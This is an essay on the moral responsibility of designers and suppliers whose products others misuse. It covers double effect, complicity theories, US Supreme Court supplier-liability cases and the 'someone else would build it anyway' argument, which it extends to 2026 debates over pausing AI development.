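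Forge designed the principle for the case of the rifle. A soldier who kills with a rifle is using it as its designer intended, so his free choice cannot make the killing unrelated to her work. She needs a justification, which Forge thinks is harder to find for a design than for a single batch of weapons. Soviet factories were justified in building T-34 tanks to fight Nazi Germany, he says, but tanks of the same design helped to suppress uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47, told *The Times* in 2006 that he was distressed when people used his rifles to kill "peaceful people", but he comforted himself that he had invented the weapon to protect his country.

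Forge holds a weapon's designer responsible for particular killings if she had reason to believe that the weapon would be used in the conflict where they happened. Otherwise she is responsible only for having provided a means to kill. Paul Mauser designed a carbine in 1898 that German killing squads used more than forty years later to murder civilians in the Soviet Union, and Forge finds it absurd to hold him responsible for those murders. Later in the same debate Forge is less careful and says that weapons researchers share responsibility for the harm when people use their weapons. The narrower version is easier to defend because it ties a designer's responsibility for a death to what she could have known about it.

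Galliott objects that the account "admits no shades of grey", although many people work on any modern weapon and some contribute far more than others. He adds that cars also kill people, and governments regulate cars and drivers rather than ban car design. Forge replies that killing is not the purpose of cars, and that blame comes in degrees even though responsibility does not. This concession matters because most disputes about designers are about how much blame they deserve.

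The robot falls somewhere between the truck and the rifle. The principle applies directly to the designer of the gun mount, because the mount's primary purpose is to hold a weapon, though an army's lawful use might justify providing it. The designer of the rail, like the truck's designer, can claim a harmless purpose, in her case holding cameras. If she never thought of rifles, she did not "knowingly" provide a means to harm, although she may still have been negligent. But if a colleague had told her what this buyer planned, she did know, and the rail's intended purpose is a weak defense. Similarly, someone who lends a neighbor a kitchen knife after hearing him threaten his wife can't excuse herself by saying that the knife was made for cooking.

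The designer who foresaw that the robot could be armed with a rifle but dismissed the risk is the hardest to judge. She is like the truck's designer, who must also know that a driver could use a truck to kill. She would probably be cleared under Forge's categories, but not under his wider view that people are responsible for what they foresee. The wider view seems the better guide here, as long as she can defend herself by showing a reasonable balance between the risk and the robot's uses. If few buyers would ever arm the robot and she could do nothing to stop them, she deserves little blame. If a cheap change to the fitting would have made arming it much harder, she was careless to dismiss the risk.

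### Life support and other safeguards

One argument holds that the engineers who developed medical life-support machines bear guilt for their overuse, which can keep patients alive long after treatment has stopped doing them any good. Whitbeck rejects this argument in *A Note on End Use and “Macro” Issues* (2011). She argues that the engineers could not have foreseen the misuse, and that other measures address it directly. Requiring hospitals to respect living wills, in which people state in advance what treatment they would refuse, can stop the overuse while keeping the machines available to patients who need them.

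Her point about foresight is persuasive for the first engineers, since overuse depended on the later habits of doctors, families and courts. It is less persuasive for anyone designing such a machine today, because the problem is well known. Her point about safeguards still applies. It suggests that the duty to prevent a misuse should fall to whoever can prevent it with the least harm to good uses, who will often be someone other than the engineer.

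But this only helps the maker if a safeguard exists and works. A living will works because hospitals generally obey the law and doctors who overtreat patients usually mean well. The man with the rifle intends to commit murder, so another rule will not stop him. The best safeguards against him are put in place before the sale or built into the machine, where the firm has more control than anyone else. Under Whitbeck's reasoning, the life-support engineer is therefore excused, but the robot firm has more to do.

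### Three cases in the US Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court has recently ruled three times in favor of suppliers sued over their customers' wrongs. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, in which a gunman killed 39 people for the Islamic State. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family said the companies knew the Islamic State was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and did too little to remove it.

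The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. It held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and that the family had not alleged such participation in the nightclub attack. The companies had treated the Islamic State much as they treated their other users, and the Court called the relationship "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". The Court said the result could differ if a supplier provides its services in an unusual way or sells a terrorist group something especially dangerous.

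In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued American gun companies over violence by its drug cartels, alleging that the companies knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers. A 2005 federal law bars most suits against gun makers for crimes that others commit with their guns, but makes an exception if the company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing firearms and thereby caused the harm. Mexico argued that the exception applied because the companies had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales.

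The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the companies assisted, and failing to police dealers more strictly did not amount to taking part in the dealers' crimes. Mexico also complained that some designs, including pistols with Spanish names, were meant to appeal to cartels. The Court answered that many law-abiding Americans buy these guns too. It did not decide whether the companies' conduct was a close enough cause of the violence, so it did not rule that the criminals' free choices broke the chain of causation.

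In *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, over music its subscribers had shared illegally. A monitoring firm had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices of copyright infringement, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). The record companies argued that Cox kept repeat offenders online for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who didn't pay. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) notes that Cox did issue warnings and suspend some accounts. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the award but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement.

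The Supreme Court reversed that finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory infringement now requires intent, which a copyright owner can show only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. A provider is not liable merely for continuing to serve a customer it knows is infringing. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but only seven joined the majority opinion. Justice Sotomayor wrote separately that the law should keep other routes to liability, including one for suppliers who materially contribute to a wrong (AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026)).

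If courts applied similar reasoning to the robot, the designer of the rail would almost certainly not be liable for the buyer's crime, even if she had thought that someone might mount a rifle on it. A firm that sold the robot after hearing about this buyer's plan would face a greater risk of liability under *Taamneh*, because it would have helped a particular person commit a particular crime. Even the gun mount would not obviously count as tailored to a wrong, since an army could use it lawfully.

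None of this shows that the designer or the firm did nothing wrong. The three cases concern when a supplier becomes a participant in someone else's offense, a narrower question than whether it took reasonable care. In the gun case, Congress had already barred most ordinary negligence claims, so the Court never had to decide whether the companies were careful. Courts also have reasons to limit liability that have little to do with blame. If Cox had to disconnect every account that drew complaints, it would cut off whole households because of one person's downloads, and a company that feared huge damages might refuse service to innocent customers.

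The courts' emphasis on intent also differs from how people ordinarily judge one another. In *Taamneh*, the companies' indifference counted in their favor, because an indifferent supplier has not joined in the attack. The designer who shrugged had not joined in the shooting either, but people would still blame her for not caring whether it happened, particularly if she could easily have made it less likely.

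## Side effects, double effect and complicity

A designer who expects a few buyers to arm the robot can still say that she never wanted anyone to get hurt. The doctrine of double effect gives that answer some weight. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm she foresees but does not intend, even where causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. He held that no private person may kill intentionally, but that people may defend themselves even if the attacker dies as a result, because the defender need only intend to save his own life. Aquinas added that a defender who uses more force than necessary still does wrong.

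The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, in her chapter of Rappert and Selgelid, gives the four conditions that an act with a foreseen bad effect has to meet:

1. The act itself is morally good, or at least neutral.
2. The person does not intend the bad effect.
3. The good effect comes directly from the act, not from the bad effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to make up for the bad one.

Her example is a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. To avoid oncoming traffic and children on a crossing ahead, the driver must swerve left, where a pedestrian has just stepped off the curb and may die. Swerving is not wrong in itself. The driver does not intend to hit the pedestrian, since her plan would still work if the car missed him. The turn, not the collision, saves the children. She is also risking one person's life to save several. The doctrine therefore permits her to swerve but does not require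 it. It would not permit her to endanger the pedestrian to avoid hitting a dog. Nor would it let her use an innocent person as a human shield to protect a larger number of people, because that plan works only by putting him in harm's way.

The designer of the rail easily meets the first three conditions. Drawing a rail is not wrong in itself, she wants customers to put cameras on it, and the cameras work whether or not anyone gets shot. She would fail the third only in an unusual case, such as if she hoped a shooting would force the government to regulate armed robots. Whether her work is permissible therefore depends almost entirely on whether the robot does enough good to justify the risk.

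### How dual use differs from the runaway car

The encyclopedia entry *Double Effect and Dual Use* treats the two ideas as parallel. Uniacke agrees that they are similar but argues that dual-use cases are not standard instances of double effect. The driver is nearly certain to hit the pedestrian, has no other way to save the children, and hits him herself. A researcher or designer usually knows only that somebody might misuse her work. She often can't tell how likely this is, because it depends on a choice that someone else has yet to make. This makes the fourth condition hard to apply, since a certain harm should count for more than a probable one.

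Uniacke then asks whether the doctrine can cover harm that results from another person's choice, and considers three cases. In one, the car hits the pedestrian only because somebody jostles him into its path. In another, the Gestapo threaten to torture or kill a hostage unless a woman reveals where a Jewish family is hiding, and she refuses. In the last, someone takes a job as a bartender, knowing that however careful she is, she will almost certainly one day serve a customer who then drives drunk and may kill somebody. Uniacke sees no reason in principle why the doctrine could not apply to all three. The woman who refuses the Gestapo does not give them the means to hurt the hostage, whereas the bartender supplies the alcohol. Uniacke thinks the bartender is probably the closest of the three to a dual-use researcher, because she does something that enables another person to do wrong.

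Uniacke argues from these cases that a person has to answer for someone else's act if she gave him the means or opportunity and could reasonably foresee the act when she did so. She has to take the harm into account when she decides what to do, but she is to blame for it only if she has no justification or excuse. Supplying the means also gives her a stronger duty to prevent the harm than other people have. The bartender, for example, has more reason to take a drunk customer's car keys than another customer does. Uniacke concludes that the duty not to harm people includes a strong, though not absolute, duty not to give others the means to harm them.

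This is close to Forge's means principle, but it doesn't depend on what an artefact is for, so it covers the rail as well as the rifle. It also covers the kitchen knife, but it requires only a justification, and a knife maker has one.

### Lack of intent is not enough

The doctrine of double effect does not excuse a harm merely because it was unintended, though people sometimes treat it as if it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. He may intend only to relieve the pain, but kidney stones do not justify risking the patient's death. Similarly, a robot firm that exposed strangers to serious danger to make its product slightly more convenient could not defend itself by saying that it meant them no harm.

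The doctrine also requires precautions. In its fuller versions, anyone who can achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so, and Uniacke adds that the driver must at least sound her horn. The political philosopher Michael Walzer goes further, arguing that people who foresee that they will harm others must accept some extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm. Soldiers might have to fly lower to hit a military target more accurately. Similarly, the robot firm might have to lose a few sales by checking customers, or pay for a fitting that is harder to adapt. Double effect therefore does little to excuse the designer who thought of rifles and shrugged, because although she may have been right that the risk was small, she never looked for a cheap way to reduce it.

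Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, reject the idea that intention affects whether an act is permissible. Suppose two designers draw identical rails and know the same facts, but one privately hopes to see a gun on hers. The danger to the public is the same, so it seems strange to say that only one of them may hand in her drawing. Some non-consequentialists agree. T. M. Scanlon thinks that a bad intention shows what was wrong with a person's reasoning, but does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

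Defenders of the doctrine have two main replies. Uniacke says that people who ignore the distinction between intended and foreseen harm, and simply try to save as many lives as possible, commit themselves to killing some innocent people as a means of saving others. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that critics have misunderstood the doctrine. He restates it by distinguishing a type of act from a particular instance of it, so that what is permissible does not depend on the character of the person acting.

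People also do not identify intentions neutrally. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. If a man diverts a runaway trolley away from five workers and kills one, most people would call the death a side effect. If he diverts it to save a rare wildflower, they may say that he intended to kill the worker, although the death is no more useful to him than in the first case. Similarly, someone who hates the idea of armed robots could conclude too quickly that the designer of the rail meant the robots to carry guns.

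For most dual-use work, though, this dispute makes little practical difference. The maker rarely intends the harm, so both sides would tell her to weigh the risk against the benefit and look for precautions. Uniacke asks whether the ethics of dual use needs the doctrine. It probably doesn't, since her test of foresight and means would be just as convincing without it.

### Helping and joining in

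Double effect concerns whether a person may act, while complicity concerns her share of the responsibility when someone else does wrong with her help. Catholic moral theology connects the two through its account of cooperation with evil, which Albino Barrera traces to the eighteenth-century theologian Alphonsus Liguori. Cooperation is formal if the helper "concurs in the bad will of the other", and material if she "concurs only in the bad act". *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil* explains that cooperation is clearly formal when the helper shares the intention that makes the wrongdoer's act wrong.

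Formal cooperation is always wrong, but material cooperation is hard to avoid. Bioethics in Brief's *Cooperation with Evil* gives the examples of a bus driver who can foresee that some passengers are on their way to do harm, and a company that supplies a large hospital with instruments for both legitimate and immoral procedures. Oderberg's *Further clarity on co-operation and morality* (2017) treats the theory of cooperation as an instance of double-effect reasoning. The material cooperator foresees the wrong without intending it, so she needs a good enough reason for helping. She needs a stronger reason if her help is closer to the wrong, or if the wrongdoer could not manage without it.

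The philosopher Christopher Kutz, in his book *Complicity*, focuses more on groups. Under his Complicity Principle, a person is accountable for what others do when she intentionally participates in their wrong, "independently of the actual difference" she makes (quoted in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer, 2018). To participate, she must intend her act as part of what the group is doing, as when one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for their picnic. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* applies this to the firebombing of Dresden. The same number of people might have died if any one airman had stayed at home, but there would be something wrong with an airman who said he therefore didn't care what had happened.

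Two of Kutz's examples are about technical work. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that it uses them to make land mines as well as consumer goods. Kutz considers him complicit even if he dislikes the company's aims, because he keeps working with it. In the second, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory on a technology that will probably be used in weapons, in research funded by the Defense Department. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she could not sustain her story psychologically.

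Pauer-Studer doubts this last claim, because some people deceive themselves so well that they could sustain almost any story. She would ask instead whether the person's description of her job is coherent, given the institution's purpose. This seems a better test for Miriam. If the laboratory exists to develop military technology, she can't coherently describe her work there as having nothing to do with weapons, however sincerely she believes it.

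Kutz's principle fits the robot less well. The designer participates in what her firm does, so she may share responsibility if the firm sells to a man it knows to be dangerous. But she and the buyer are not acting together. Lawson (2013) extends the principle from people who intentionally participate in a collective harm to those who knowingly do so. This would cover reluctant employees more easily, but a supplier and a customer still wouldn't count as a group.

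### What makes a contribution weightier

Chiara Lepora, of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a theory that works better for outsiders. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book of the same name, they define complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are co-principals rather than accomplices, and each is fully responsible for it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* illustrates the difference with a researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm, and so contributes to whatever harm others do with it, and consultants who customize and install a biometric database so that an oppressive government can track innocent people, which makes them co-principals.

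An accomplice doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's aim. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies this view of complicity to fertility doctors whose clinics promote expensive treatments of unproven value. A doctor is complicit if her contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental, and if she knows, or is to blame for not knowing, that she is contributing to something wrong.

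How complicit she is depends partly on how much the wrongdoer needs her contribution. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Lepora and Goodin assess this in advance, because morality is supposed to guide people before they act. They weight each way the wrong might happen by its probability and ask in what proportion of them her contribution would be necessary. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that this buyer, if he shoots someone, will need the rail. The rail's "centrality" is then 0.8, and it would be lower if he could easily buy a similar robot elsewhere. A contribution can count even if it turns out to make no difference. The second gunman in an assassination is complicit even though the first one's shot was fatal, because the first gun might have jammed. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, uses the same reasoning to argue that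 one customer among millions still contributes, very slightly, to a retailer's wrongdoing.

Closeness also matters, which Lepora and Goodin define as the number of choices and chance events still to come before the wrong occurs. Handing over a finished robot is closer to the shooting than drawing one of its parts. But an early act can weigh heavily if nobody can reverse it. A firm can hold an order until it ships, but a designer who posts the plans for a gun mount online can't get them back. The contributor's part in the planning matters too. A scientist who helps plan a nuclear bomb has a very different role from one who does a technical job to someone else's specification purely for the pay, though both are complicit.

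*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* reproduces a formula that combines these factors:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on how freely she acted and how much she knew. B is how bad the wrong is, C is the size of her contribution, and S is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. She can be to blame even if S is zero, but not if R is zero, as it is for a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. For an engineer whose boss threatens to fire her, R is reduced but not zero. The formula has at least one odd result. Since B does not appear in the second part, sharing a shoplifter's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a murderer's. The formula is more useful as a checklist of what to consider than as a way to calculate blame.

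Lepora and Goodin also depart from double effect in how they describe a justified contribution. They consider aid workers who must give supplies to a warlord to reach starving people. Under double effect, this could be simply permissible. Lepora and Goodin would say that the aid workers do something wrong for a good enough reason, and they prefer this to denying the wrong on the grounds that the workers' intentions are pure. In Stanbury and colleagues' terms, complicity is always blameworthy to some extent, but whether a person is to blame overall depends on how she responds. She might challenge the practice, reduce her part in it or explain openly why she is going ahead.

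### The four designers again

Double effect hardly applies to the designer who never thought of rifles, because it concerns harm that a person foresees. A theory of complicity can apply to her, since it includes people who should have known, but "negligent" describes her better than "complicit". On Katz's reading of Lepora and Goodin, complicity requires that she should have known the wrongdoer was doing wrong or planning to, and the buyer may not have had a plan when she drew the rail. Even if it is enough that she should have known of a general risk of misuse, many choices separated her drawing from the shooting.

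The two ideas can lead to different judgments of the designer who thought of rifles and did nothing. If the risk really was small and no reasonable precaution existed, double effect permits what she did. Lepora and Goodin would still say that she has to answer for her part, though a brief answer might be enough. If she ignored a reasonable precaution, both ideas count against her.

Both also condemn the designer who heard about this buyer and kept quiet, although she shared none of his aims. Once she knew about him, she had to weigh one sale against a likely killing, not the good that all the firm's robots do against a remote possibility. Lepora and Goodin accept that merely overlooking a wrong can fall short of complicity, but they judge contributions in advance, so her silence counts as one if there was a realistic chance that the firm would have listened to her. On Uniacke's view, she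 had a stronger duty than a stranger to speak up because she had helped to supply the means.

The gun mount raises what philosophers call the problem of closeness. Its designer might claim that she intended only to hold a rifle steady and that any deaths were a side effect. *How the Doctrine of Double Effect Rhetoric Harms Patients* recounts Philippa Foot's reply to a similar excuse. Explorers are trapped in a cave by a fat man stuck in the opening, and they blow him up with dynamite. Foot says they can't claim that they meant only to make him smaller, because his death is too close to what they aimed at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody has found a clear way to decide how close is too close, but shooting is surely close enough to the purpose of a gun mount.

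It also matters which shooting she intended. If she designed the mount for an army's lawful use, she did not intend this buyer's murder, and the test under double effect is whether the military benefit justified the risk and whether she tried to keep the mount away from civilians. Because she had never heard of the buyer and didn't share his purpose, she may be less complicit in the murder than the designer who drew only a rail for cameras but knew what the buyer was planning. But if she built the mount to his order and knew what it was for, she is in the same position as the consultants who installed the database, and she and the buyer committed the murder together.

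## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, a contribution counts for less if the wrongdoer could easily have got the same help elsewhere. A designer whose boss asks her to draw a gun mount might go further and say that her choice doesn't matter at all, because a colleague will draw the mount if she won't. This is the replaceability argument, and it has three steps:

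1. If I refuse, someone else will do the work.
2. So my refusal will not prevent any harm.
3. So I may do the work.

Politicians often use this argument to defend arms exports. Tony Blair said in 2002 that if Britain stopped its defence industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply" (quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*). When Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas against pro-democracy protesters in 2014, Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, called this "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought the gas from the US. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* quotes Hammond and notes that others had used the same argument to defend arming apartheid South Africa.

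The argument can fail in two ways. Someone else may do the work later or less well, in which case refusing would prevent some harm. And even if refusing would prevent nothing, the argument depends on the assumption that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse.

### George and the keener rival

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to go out to work, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory researching chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such warfare, and the older man is not too keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless. He adds that if George refuses,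 the job will go to someone without scruples who will probably advance the research faster.

Utilitarians judge an act by the resulting happiness and suffering, so Williams thinks they must tell George to accept, and must find the answer obvious. They are committed to what he calls negative responsibility, which means that if George knows refusing will lead to a worse outcome than accepting, he is responsible for the worse outcome. Williams objects that this leaves out the rival, who has his own aims. George's refusal would give the rival an opportunity, but it would not make him do anything.

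George's opposition to these weapons is also more than a preference. Williams calls it a commitment, a cause or project that a person may build his life around. He thinks it absurd to expect someone to drop a commitment because other people's plans have changed which choice has the best consequences. He uses "integrity" to mean the connection between what a person does and what he takes most seriously. Utilitarianism breaks that connection if it requires George to count his opposition as one satisfaction among many and then discard it.

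A utilitarian might justify a refusal by counting George's guilt as a harm of accepting. Williams replies that if accepting is best, guilt about it is irrational by utilitarian standards, so a utilitarian can't consistently give it much weight. Accepting also wouldn't set a bad precedent, because George's decision isn't public enough to influence many people.

Williams thinks integrity can sometimes be outweighed. In his companion example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visiting botanist, kills one himself. Williams supposes that Jim should probably do it, although he thinks utilitarians make the decision look too easy. One difference he considers between the cases is that the captives are standing in front of Jim, while George's victims are hypothetical or in the future. Jim's refusal would also lead to nineteen more deaths,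 while George's would lead to an unknown amount of extra weapons research.

Integrity explains why George may refuse better than it explains what is wrong with the work. His wife sees nothing particularly wrong with it, so if she were the chemist, integrity would give her no reason to turn the job down. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, adds that commitments can rest on a mistake. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks he showed more integrity than he would have by refusing on principle. Taking the job might serve George's commitment if he cares most about reducing the harm from chemical weapons, but it can't if he cares most about having no part in making them.

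### Glover's bandits

Jonathan Glover defended the consequentialist approach to such cases in 1975, but he thought that people often add up the consequences incorrectly. In his example, a hundred villagers each have a plate of a hundred baked beans. A hundred bandits raid the village and each eats one plateful, so the villagers go hungry. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so they return and each takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in Glover's words as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013). Together, however, they have emptied every plate, just as they did the week before.

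Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total rather than for nothing. The bandits ate 10,000 beans between them, so each is responsible for a hundred, or one villager's lunch. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of class notes on the paper, calls this the principle of divisibility. The principle applies to harms that build up gradually, such as pollution. Glover treats elections differently because they have a sharp threshold. Once a candidate has enough votes to win, further votes change nothing.

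George's position differs from a bandit's because someone else would take his place. If one bandit stays at home and nobody replaces him, every villager keeps a bean. If another bandit is waiting to join the raid, the villagers lose just as much. The principle of divisibility therefore rebuts the excuse "my part is too small to matter", but not the excuse "another person would do my part". Glover accepts that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong.

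But he thinks such acts are rarer than they look. People go from the true claim "my donation won't end the famine" to the usually false one "my donation won't help anyone". Some effects also spiral, as when a political party loses a few supporters, looks less likely to win and then loses more. Similarly, a chemist who turns down a weapons job may make it easier for the next chemist to refuse.

### What the replacement would do

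MacAskill measures the difference a worker makes by subtracting what a replacement would have done. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. The same method can be applied to workers whose jobs cause harm.

Suppose the laboratory's programme will end in five years. Over that time George would do 70 units of harm and his rival 100, or 20 a year. If the rival would start immediately, George prevents 30 units by accepting. More generally, the expected harm if he refuses is:

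(1 − p) × r × (5 − d)

Here p is the chance that his refusal deters the rival and nobody else takes the post, r is the harm the replacement would do each year, and d is the delay in years before the replacement starts. Accepting the post reduces the total harm only if the expression is more than 70.

| If George refuses | Expected harm | Effect of accepting instead |
|---|---|---|
| The rival starts immediately | 100 | Prevents 30 |
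| The rival starts a year late | 80 | Prevents 10 |
| The rival starts two years late | 60 | Adds 10 |
| A less able replacement does 12 units a year | 60 | Adds 10 |
| There is a 40 percent chance that the post stays empty | 60 | Adds 10 |
| The rival starts a year late, with a 20 percent chance that the post stays empty | 64 | Adds 6 |

The verdict here is reversed if the delay exceeds eighteen months or if the chance that the post stays empty exceeds 30 percent. A one-year delay is not enough. The last row combines a delay and a chance of deterrence that would each be too small alone. Timing could matter much more if the harm were concentrated in a short period. For example, a one-year delay might prevent all the harm from a weapon intended for a war that would end within a year.

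Williams stipulates that the rival is keener than George, but real employers usually offer a job to the person they expect to do it best. In a harmful job, the best candidate may well do the most harm. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which had helped to popularise the replaceability argument, made this point about ability when it withdrew the argument's simplest version in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It added that an employer may fail to fill the post at the same salary, and apologised for having sometimes used the argument as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs.

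Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticises the simple comparison between a worker and one replacement because it ignores the chain of further replacements. Suppose the rival already does 100 units of harm at a second laboratory, which would replace him with someone who would do 50. If George accepts the job, he does 70 units and the rival still does 100, for a total of 170. If he refuses, the rival takes the job and the total is 150. Keeping a zealous chemist out of one laboratory does little good if he is just as zealous in another.

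Comparing total harm also leaves out who is harmed. MacAskill points out that a worker who does less harm than her replacement would have done may still harm different people. If George's research led to a weapon that killed people whom the rival's work would have spared, it would be little comfort to them that the rival's work would have killed more people elsewhere.

MacAskill's strongest example of someone who did less harm than his replacement would have is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the money to save 1,200 Jews and deliberately kept the factories inefficient. George might do some good by working slowly, but he would have to keep it up for years among colleagues who wanted results. MacAskill warns that people can lose their ideals in such jobs. If George gradually became as productive as his rival, he would no longer prevent the 30 units he had hoped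 to prevent.

An arms seller has even more to find out before claiming that a sale makes no difference. Christensen lists how much the buyer wants and when, whether other suppliers can meet the demand, what they charge, and whether their governments might refuse a licence. A cheaper supplier may leave the buyer with money for more weapons. Britain's 2015 licence for Hong Kong set no limit on quantity, and a government can hardly know that the sales made no difference if it doesn't know how much it has allowed companies to sell. Christensen also says that buyers usually have a reason for choosing one supplier over another. The man who armed the robot probably chose that model for a reason too, and if the reason was the rail, another firm's robot might not have suited him.

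### No difference, no wrong, no blame

People who use the replaceability argument tend to treat three claims as one: that refusing would change nothing, that taking part is permissible, and that the person who takes part is blameless. The first is a factual claim, and it can be true even when taking part is plainly wrong. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a man whom a hitman is about to shoot. It is still wrong for someone else to shoot him first, even though he will die either way.

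Christensen discusses a version of Jim's case by the philosopher Victor Tadros. The soldier means to kill only one villager, and if Jim kills the villager for him, Jim gets some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager is no worse off, but Jim surely may not kill him. This doesn't settle whether arms sales are wrong, because Jim intends to kill, whereas a seller may only foresee that a regime will misuse its weapons. Christensen suggests another objection that applies to both Jim and the seller, which is that they treat the victims' plight as an opportunity for gain.

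He also argues that a sale can make victims worse off even when another country would have supplied the same weapons. People who learn who armed their oppressors may reasonably conclude that the seller doesn't care what happens to them, and this insult is a further harm on top of their physical suffering. This is a fair objection to the claim that a sale changes nothing, but the insult is a small harm compared with what the weapons do, and it would rarely decide the matter if the sale had any real benefit for the victims.

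Whether an act is permissible is also a separate question from whether the person deserves blame. If George would be wrong to take the job, his poor health and his children's distress may still excuse him. A seller may check carefully and have good reason to think that a rival will supply the goods, yet be mistaken. Her sale does harm, but she deserves much less blame than a seller who never checked. Christensen describes an official who approves a sale without looking at the evidence, which would have shown that the sale made no difference. The official still risked other people's lives, even though the sale happened to be harmless.

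Motive also matters for blame. Some exporters sell to an oppressive regime only when they expect the sale to make no difference because a rival would make it instead. Others would sell regardless, so they can't honestly cite the rival as a reason.

### "Our rivals will build it"

Governments and companies make the same argument about their competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a decision not to build AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers." He adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that where many actors can build powerful AI, its risks depend heavily on how they build it. This resembles the older chemist's advice to George that if somebody is going to do the work, it had better be somebody careful.

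But George's rival would be equally zealous whatever George did, whereas a country's rivals may respond to what it does. Suppose two countries would both prefer that neither built a weapon, but each would rather build it than be the only one without it. Neither will build it if each expects the other to hold back, but both will if each expects the other to build, and each will then see the other's weapon as proof that it was right. Countries that accept the argument can therefore bring about the race they predicted. But if one country would build the weapon regardless, the other could not prevent that by holding back, and holding back might be dangerous.

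The debate in September shows how hard it is to tell which situation one is in. Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, rather than concluding that Anthropic should build as fast as possible. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, responded favourably. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said the US could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese experts saw both positions as attempts to contain China. Such suspicion could make a race more likely, though a few experts in one newspaper are weak evidence of what the Chinese government will do.

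Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation changes what is profitable. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, and doubts that companies in that position should police themselves. This is a reason for outsiders to check what Amodei says about rivals, though it doesn't refute it.

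The argument that someone else would build it anyway depends partly on how soon a rival would catch up. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the US can slow its research because its main advantage is in computing power. It has about nine times as much as China and a lead of several years, while its lead in research is only a few months. If this is right, a US slowdown would not quickly let China catch up, and the US would have time to find out whether China was willing to slow down too.

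A refusal can also be designed to encourage others to join it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading AI company publicly stop its research on new capabilities and resume training if its competitors don't follow. During the pause, its staff would move to safety research and products. If nobody joined, the company would lose some time but keep its place in the industry. Irving admits that the condition makes the promise harder to keep, since the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors were doing.

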